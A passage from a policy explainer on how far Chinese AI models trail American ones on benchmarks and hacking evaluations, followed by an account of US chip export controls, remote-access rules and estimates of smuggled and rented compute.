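Outside estimates for V4 Pro also vary. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at 2.2 months on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. It finds that V4 Pro performs like a five-month-old model on short tasks but worse than a seven-month-old one on a long simulated attack.

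Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and claimed that its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less than ten weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall capability matched that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which put it about six months behind. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at coding. But on PortBench it scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61% and Mythos Preview 80%.

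GLM-5.2's maths results show that easy tests can add little to a comparison of models. It scored 97.8% on one competition paper, ahead of Mythos Preview's 95.0%, but CAISI had used a special prompt that Z.ai recommends. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower, a larger difference than the gap between the two models.

### Tests of hacking

Chinese models have been catching up in hacking, the capability that worries governments most. UK AISI compared models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. GLM-5.2 performed like American models four months older on the short tasks and almost seven months older on the networks. For most of 2025, UK AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because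 a model with the necessary hacking skill can still stall on a network if it loses track of a long plan.

The UK and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, a week after its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, and scores how far it gets towards taking control of the program. K3 scored 32%, compared with an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models reached it on about 20 of the 41.

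The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 computers. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had completed it six and seven times in ten.

The institutes called these results preliminary and ran only a few tests, because of how K3 was hosted. They switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The network had no defenders and a way in that was left on purpose, so one success in ten means that K3 can break into a small, badly protected network if someone gives it a foothold.

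The 44-point difference on ExploitBench may also reflect a lag of only a few months. In CAISI's earlier run of the same benchmark, GPT-5.5, an April model, scored 41%. American scores had risen so quickly by July that a model three or four months behind could score far below the leaders. The comparison between the runs is rough, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's own scores. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. Axios' headline, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), therefore fits the CyberGym result but not the ExploitBench one. If Z.ai's ExploitBench score is comparable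 with CAISI's, though, GLM-5.3 came close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which had been announced four months earlier.

A model behind the frontier can still do harm. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 created working attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

### The newest general models

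Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three rivals were less than two months old, so K3 seemed to have reached the frontier, but scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or "agentic" work (using software over many steps), and none tested hacking, biology or very long documents. K3 was excellent at some useful things, including web design and writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

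The estimated gap depended heavily on the index. K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with about five months on the ECI. scaling01 objected that agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and suggested treating it as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems right, but everyday usefulness is what a company choosing a model would want to measure.

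GLM-5.3 then did well on a coding test that Z.ai did not run itself. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* reports that the model ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects.

The newest figures are for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps one scale when its underlying tests change. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models with 337 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. Raschka's chart shows a 64-day gap for K3.1 Pro, but its gap at first release was shorter because Moonshot had been selling access since October, before it published the weights. On the Intelligence Index, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached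 a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models.

K3.1 Pro allows an early check of the July forecast. It scored higher on the Progress Index than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 had rated almost equal to Mythos Preview. By these comparisons, Moonshot matched Mythos Preview about seven months after Anthropic announced it, sooner than the nearly nine months forecast. Epoch's index might give a later date.

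### Why the estimates disagree

A public benchmark's tasks can end up in a model's training data, and a lab can train on similar tasks until the score rises. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 fit this pattern, scoring respectably on SWE-bench Verified and poorly on PortBench.

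Tuning to the public tests probably explains part of the difference, but private tests may also be harder or cover different skills. CAISI's tests are also less private for American companies than for Chinese ones, because it runs Chinese models on its own servers but sends its questions to American models through cloud services. There is no sign that American labs have trained on those questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) has also moved toward private tests, announcing in October that private datasets made up most of its index for the first time.

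Practical use is another check on whether a model was merely tuned to do well on tests. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, describes its author's doubts: "Surely the models aren't as good as they look." But the author kept hearing from AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, which would be unlikely if it were good only at tests.

Most comparisons ignore price. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American model in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. At advertised prices, one attempt at UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Both institutes gave models the same token budget. If they had set the same spending limit instead, V4 Pro could have made about 70 attempts for every one by Opus, which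 would help on tasks where one successful attempt is enough.

The newest Chinese models are less of a bargain. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the model's average cost as $2.11 per task. The model used 150 million tokens to finish the index, compared with 87 million for the median model.

**The tester's interests.** CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The same release described the models as "American vs. adversary AI" and reported that one American model was 35% cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best.

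That is a good reason to look closely at CAISI's methods, which hold up fairly well. CAISI has since published results less favorable to Lutnick's position, including V4 Pro's low costs and GLM-5.2's six-month gap. UK AISI, which is not part of the US government but works closely with CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. The weak point is PortBench, which weighs heavily in the results and which outsiders cannot inspect. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have at least as much at stake when they choose which of their own scores to publish.

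**Unreleased models.** Nearly all these estimates use release dates, and American companies have recently held models back. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and released a related public model, Claude Fable 5, in early June. An estimate based on Fable 5's release therefore understates the American lead by about three and a half months. In July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained still stronger models, and that K3 looked close to the frontier partly because those models were unreleased.

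Chinese labs may also hold models back, but the publicly known delays are short. Z.ai, for example, planned to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Counting private models would therefore probably increase most estimates of the gap, though only the labs know by how much.

### Is the gap closing?

| Measure | Change over time | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb, scaling01) | almost 10 months for DeepSeek V3, 3.4 for GLM-5.2, about 1.5 for K3 | Closing, to July 2026 |
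| Progress Index, when weights came out (Raschka) | 130 days for R1, 95 for K3, 64 for K3.1 Pro | Closing |
| Hacking (UK AISI) | 6–10 months in 2025, 4–7 in mid-2026 | Closing |
| General ability (CAISI) | about 8 months for V4 Pro, about 6 for GLM-5.2 | Perhaps closing; only two models |
| ECI, open-weight models (Epoch AI) | 3 months in an earlier analysis, 4 since January 2026 | Roughly steady |
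| Arena votes (Tunguz (2026)) | open and closed models level for most of 2025, then a new closed lead | Widening in early 2026 |

The gap is closing fastest in coding and agentic work, where most of the money is. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a post from an AI software company, reports that open models went from 15 months behind in coding to one or two, while the gap grew moderately on most other benchmarks. One of the company's trend lines projected that open models would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best of them 93 days behind. Another trend line showed a steady gap of just under five months. The company said the contrast between its trend lines showed how hard the gap is to measure.

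Long forecasts have the same problem. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01's trend lines cross in late 2027, and Chinese models take the lead. On the ECI, the lines never cross, because Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and Moonshot about 14. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported a forecast in late November that the gap could widen to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

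By a reasonable estimate, the best Chinese models available to the public were three to six months behind the best American ones in the second half of 2026. The gap was shorter in coding, and longer on unfamiliar problems and in building working attacks. Chinese labs have gained ground since 2024 on most of the measures, but no Chinese model leads overall on any of them.

A government can't predict from the size of the gap alone what would happen if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish the capability that Chinese labs build with their own chips, talent and data from the capability they derive from the United States, for example by distilling American models or smuggling chips. A five-month American pause might let Chinese labs catch up if they depend mainly on their own resources,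 but they would slow down too if they depend heavily on American models.

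## How do US controls on AI chips work, and how have they changed?

Chips are easier for Washington to withhold than anything else Chinese labs get from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed its controls every year since it introduced them in October 2022. Most revisions closed a gap that companies had found in the previous version, but in 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration also let some restricted chips back into China.

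### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods. AI chips come under entry 3A090, and the computers that contain them under 4A090. A company must apply for a licence to send either to a restricted destination, and officials judge the application under a set policy. Under a "presumption of denial" they nearly always refuse. Under "case-by-case review" they weigh the details, and under a "presumption of approval" they normally agree. BIS can therefore loosen a control a great deal by changing the policy, without taking any chips off the list.

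Many of the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan reach their buyers without entering the United States. BIS controls these chips through the *foreign direct product rule*. If a factory abroad uses American technology, software or machines to make a listed chip, the chip falls under US export law. All advanced chip factories depend on some American equipment, so BIS can control even chips that no American company designed.

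Other controls depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer will do. The *Entity List* names companies and institutions that suppliers need a licence to send certain goods to. Each entry specifies which goods, and can include everything US export law covers. BIS can list a company because of the risk it poses, without proving that it broke the law. *End-use controls* apply when a seller knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the goods will go into something forbidden, such as a Chinese supercomputer. *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, a summary of the October 2022 package, also lists limits on "US persons". An American engineer needs a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if the factory uses no American parts.

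The US limits exports of chipmaking tools because China could otherwise use them to replace the chips it cannot buy. The limits apply to tools for factories that make advanced processors (roughly the 14-nanometre generation and later), advanced working memory or advanced flash storage. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make many of the machines. Japan and the Netherlands, where most of the other leading toolmakers are based, brought in their own limits in 2023.

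### How BIS measures a chip

BIS decides whether a chip needs a licence mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. The speed must be for ordinary "dense" calculations, not the doubled figure in many advertisements, which assumes the chip can skip zeros. If a chip works with several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

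Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length stops a designer from lowering a chip's TPP by quoting its speed on longer numbers.

The table applies the formula to four Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications. "Link speed" is how fast a chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips, and "memory speed" is how fast it reads its own memory.

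| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillions a second) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Over the October 2022 limits? | Over the October 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because Nvidia improved only its memory.

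### October 2022: why the H800 was legal

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued the first controls, it said advanced chips could help China build weapons of mass destruction, modernise its military and abuse human rights. It did not mention commercial rivalry as a reason. The licence requirement still covered the whole country, because the same chip can train a chatbot or a weapons-design model and US officials cannot monitor how a data centre in China uses it.

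A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two thresholds. Its processing performance had to be at least 4,800, and its link speed had to be at least 600 gigabytes a second, as Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records. Nvidia's older A100 met both, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia made the H800 by cutting the H100's link speed to 400 without changing its processing performance. The H800 had more than three times the performance threshold, but it was legal to sell because its link speed was below the limit.

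BIS looked at link speed because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips idle. But engineers can partly make up for slow links with better software, as DeepSeek did for V3.

### October 2023: why Nvidia built the H20

A year later, BIS dropped link speed from the test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It said it was correcting the earlier rule to serve the same military objectives more effectively. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the H800.

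The new test also used *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have sold many small chips that each stayed under the TPP limit and were as powerful as an H100 when combined. Weaker data-centre chips needed a licence if they had either of these combinations:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

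The H20 fell just below both limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 below the first. Nvidia built it on the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100 but disabled most of the computing power, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

Neither measure counted memory speed, and the rules no longer considered link speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 full-speed links and faster memory than the H100. This made it much better at running models than its TPP suggests. To produce each token for a single user, a chip has to read all the parameters the model is using. If they take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can produce tokens slightly faster with 15% of the H100's TPP. The H100 is better at serving many users at once, because it can then use each reading of the parameters for many calculations, and it is far better for training.

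In the same rule, BIS extended the licence requirement to other countries from which chips might reach China, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operate. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company would face a presumption of denial, while most other buyers in the newly covered countries could expect approval.

Some companies had complained that the 2022 rule was too complicated and came with too little warning. BIS simplified the calculation but defended the short notice, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and chipmaking machines. But after Nvidia brought out the H800 chip in March 2023, those buyers had about seven months to stockpile it.

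### December 2024: memory and machines

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked beside a processor to feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Huawei can design a good AI processor and get SMIC to manufacture it, but the processor will spend much of its time waiting for data if the memory is slow.

BIS restricted HBM in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), published in the last weeks of the Biden administration. It also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to the controls, put 140 organisations on the Entity List and extended the controls to more tools made abroad. The stated aim was to make it harder for China to produce its own advanced chips for weapons and military AI. HBM could still be sold as part of a processor that was itself legal to sell, so Nvidia could keep shipping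 the H20.

### The AI diffusion rule, and the gap it left

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to set one system of controls for the whole world with the AI diffusion rule. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted security conditions. It left 18 close allies almost unrestricted, kept the ban on sales to China and other embargoed countries, and capped sales to everyone else. The standard cap per country was a total of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also required licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models.

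In May 2025, two days before most of the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners.

The withdrawal of the diffusion rule led exporters to ask whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad still applied, because the rule had moved that requirement into a different part of the regulations. BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance confirming that the requirement had applied all along (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the intervening year, and that the guidance did not require data centres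 to stop using them.

A less well-known rule from the same week of January 2025 remained in force. BIS wanted to stop Chinese designers from using front companies to order AI chips from foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or a trusted factory or packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The usual limit was 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

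### The H20 ban and the H200 licences

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, which were not part of the 2023 test.

The ban lasted three months. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Officials defended the reversal by arguing that it was better to have China depend on an inferior American chip than turn to Huawei, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick also linked it to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. Neither reason had much to do with supercomputers. The H20 had not changed since April, but the administration had decided to use it for bargaining.

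It went much further in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved the H200, with 6.7 times the H20's TPP, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That includes AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as another example and which has a TPP of about 20,900, but not Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

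An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list those who will use the chips remotely from China, Russia and six other places.

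BIS said its reason was to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, which does not explain how selling China a stronger chip would help. The policy's aim is clearer from its conditions, which are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The 2022 controls aimed to deny China the best chips, but the new policy accepts large sales as long as the United States keeps more and better chips for itself.

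Under the rule, a Chinese company could now get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, but it still faced a presumption of denial if it wanted to install the same chips in Singapore. BIS estimated that the change would bring 100 more licence applications a year. An American licence did not guarantee a sale, because Beijing had its own reasons for limiting H200 imports.

### November 2026: renting chips abroad

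Chinese labs could still rent chips that the controls barred them from buying. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an opinion that BIS issued in January 2009 and confirmed in 2014. BIS had concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because no goods or software changed hands. That was reasonable for the cloud services of 2009, but by 2026 it meant that a Chinese lab could legally train a model in Malaysia on chips it was not allowed to own there.

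BIS restricted the practice on 16 November 2026 in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", the administration's official term, to mean AI in general. The rule's stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips to train and run models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and other military or intelligence work. In a press statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes its own rules, and this exception fits reports of a split in the administration over chip sales.

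BIS attached the restriction to the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The same applies if a data centre already has the chips and later starts renting them to such customers. Officials will review applications case by case.

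*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 758 H100s or H200s, which have a TPP of 15,832 each. The 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used for V3 exceed the threshold, with a combined TPP of 32.4 million, but the 512 chips it used for R1 total only 8.1 million. A lab just under the threshold could still repeat V3's main training run, but it would take almost five months instead of two.

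The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one, so it seems to let a Chinese company rent amounts below the threshold in several unconnected data centres. That would be of little use for training one large model but practical for serving customers.

Data centres that were already renting out more than this had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed, because BIS considers them less dangerous. But the same chips can switch between running a recommender and training a language model, so data centres will need some way of checking what their customers do.

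The rule makes three other changes:

- **High-risk countries:** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies building data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The government can add more countries, and it threatens import restrictions against those that tolerate evasion.
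- **Foreign foundries:** Designers based in restricted countries, or with a parent there, have fewer ways to show that a chip is not an AI processor. The aim is to give Washington more oversight of Chinese companies that order advanced chips from factories in other countries.
- **The diffusion rule:** BIS formally repealed most of it, including the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made AI chips.

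John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as the end of a loophole that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The loophole is not quite closed, because BIS regulates chips that leave the United States or move between companies abroad. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

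Parts of the rule may also be open to challenge. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Licensing officials will largely determine how strict the rule becomes. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Goujon and Reynolds consider a future in which the administration steers Chinese customers to American cloud companies instead of cutting them off. It could do that through case-by-case review, without a new rule.

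### Megaspeed and the problem of enforcement

A week after the rule appeared, BIS added Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export law, which officials will refuse by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that BIS did not claim that a diversion had taken place.

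US officials had been investigating whether Megaspeed supplied American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS, and then held up the listing for months even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it. If these allegations are true, the department delayed because it was unwilling to use a power it already had, and no new threshold or list of countries would have prevented the delay.

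Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November at the board's request after the case became public, but was back in the job by early December. He then appeared at a Senate hearing that AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2026) describes as "bruising", and lawmakers also held closed hearings. The hearings matter for enforcement because BIS makes most licensing decisions in private, and Congress is one of the few bodies that can demand an explanation.

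The Entity List covers only the companies it names, so a sister company can keep buying. BIS tried to fix this in September 2025 with an "affiliates rule" that would automatically cover any company at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS therefore had to name Megaspeed's companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand one by one.

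Suppliers reacted to the November measures before BIS had time to decide many licence applications. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks paused loans for data centres. Some of this caution may fade once companies learn which licences they can get, but it suggests that fear of investigation can restrain suppliers as much as the wording of a rule, at least for a few weeks.

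### Bills before Congress

BIS can reverse any of these rules as quickly as it made them, which is one reason members of Congress want to put some of the controls into law. Nanos and colleagues name two bills to watch next.

The Remote Access Security Act would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, to cover remote use of controlled chips. BIS could then regulate chip rental directly instead of through controls on chip shipments. This would give the November rule a stronger legal basis and could also cover data centres inside the United States. The House passed a version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

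The MATCH Act would press allies, above all the Netherlands and Japan, to bring their limits on sales of chipmaking machines to China into line with American ones. If they refused, Washington would apply its own rules to their machines. American toolmakers have long complained that foreign competitors can sell and service equipment in China that they cannot. The Dutch and Japanese governments would probably resent the pressure, and the controls depend on their cooperation.

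This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If either bill has not passed by then, it must start again in the next Congress, where the Democrats will have majorities after their gains in November.

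## How have Chinese labs kept up, and have the controls slowed them?

Four years after the first chip controls, the best Chinese models open to the public were only three to six months behind the best American ones. Chinese labs kept up through efficient engineering, chips they bought, smuggled, rented or ordered from Chinese designers, and answers copied from American models. The mix matters for policy because Washington can close only some of these routes.

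### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count from spring 2026, puts the computing power available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This unit measures each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers relative to that of an Nvidia H100.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
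| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

Just over half of the total came through smuggling or remote access. If nearly all the chips abroad are American designs, which seems likely, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power came from American chips. The controls had pushed most of the supply of those chips onto indirect routes but had not cut it off.

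A second analyst, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million, without having seen the first figure. The match offers only limited reassurance because both estimates involve a lot of guessing, and Corvino admits in ChinaTalk that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

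The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Its figure is lower because it counts only chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones.

### Better algorithms and older chips

DeepSeek could train V3 on only 2,048 chips because its algorithms were efficient. That efficiency does less to explain why Chinese labs stay close to American ones, because American labs can read DeepSeek's papers and use the same techniques on more chips. Anthropic calls better algorithms "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", which is right as long as both sides know the same techniques. The lab that is behind still has one advantage, because it learns from the leader which ideas work and can skip the failed experiments.

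Chips bought before the October 2023 rules, mostly A100s, A800s and H800s, come to only about 218,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count, or 8% of the total. They mattered more in 2024, when China had far less computing power from other sources.

The H20 is easy to underrate if it is judged only by computing power. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the ban of April 2025, and by that measure they equal just 224,000 H100s. In memory speed, which matters more for serving users, they equal nearly 1.8 million.

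Before the US restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese firms also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch estimated the quantity in two ways and blended the results:

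1. **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Indictments and press investigations alleged the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it because investigators probably detect only about a quarter of what goes missing. The median result was 530,000.
2. **Chips on sale inside China.** Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely volume each one sold, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The median was 700,000.

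Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other case, involving Megaspeed, accounts for about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspection of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. The detection rate is even more uncertain, and Epoch based its estimate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

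Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate a higher amount, enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would run 750,000 to a million chips, equivalent to one to two million H100s depending on the chip models. SemiAnalysis published its figure in late 2026, so it should include chips that arrived after the period Epoch's estimate covers.

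Public trade statistics provide part of the evidence. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. SemiAnalysis therefore looks at prices. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. SemiAnalysis values this trade at $11 billion or more for the year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar mismatch of about $3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024–25.

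Customs data cannot identify a chip, so SemiAnalysis is wrong to call these public numbers "infallible". It also sells the detailed version of its data to subscribers. But the indictments, the dealers' stock and the customs prices all suggest smuggling, and they would be hard to explain unless it was on a large scale.

Smuggled chips are worth somewhat less to a lab than legal ones because Nvidia won't repair them, and in a cluster of thousands, some chips fail every week.

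### Rented chips

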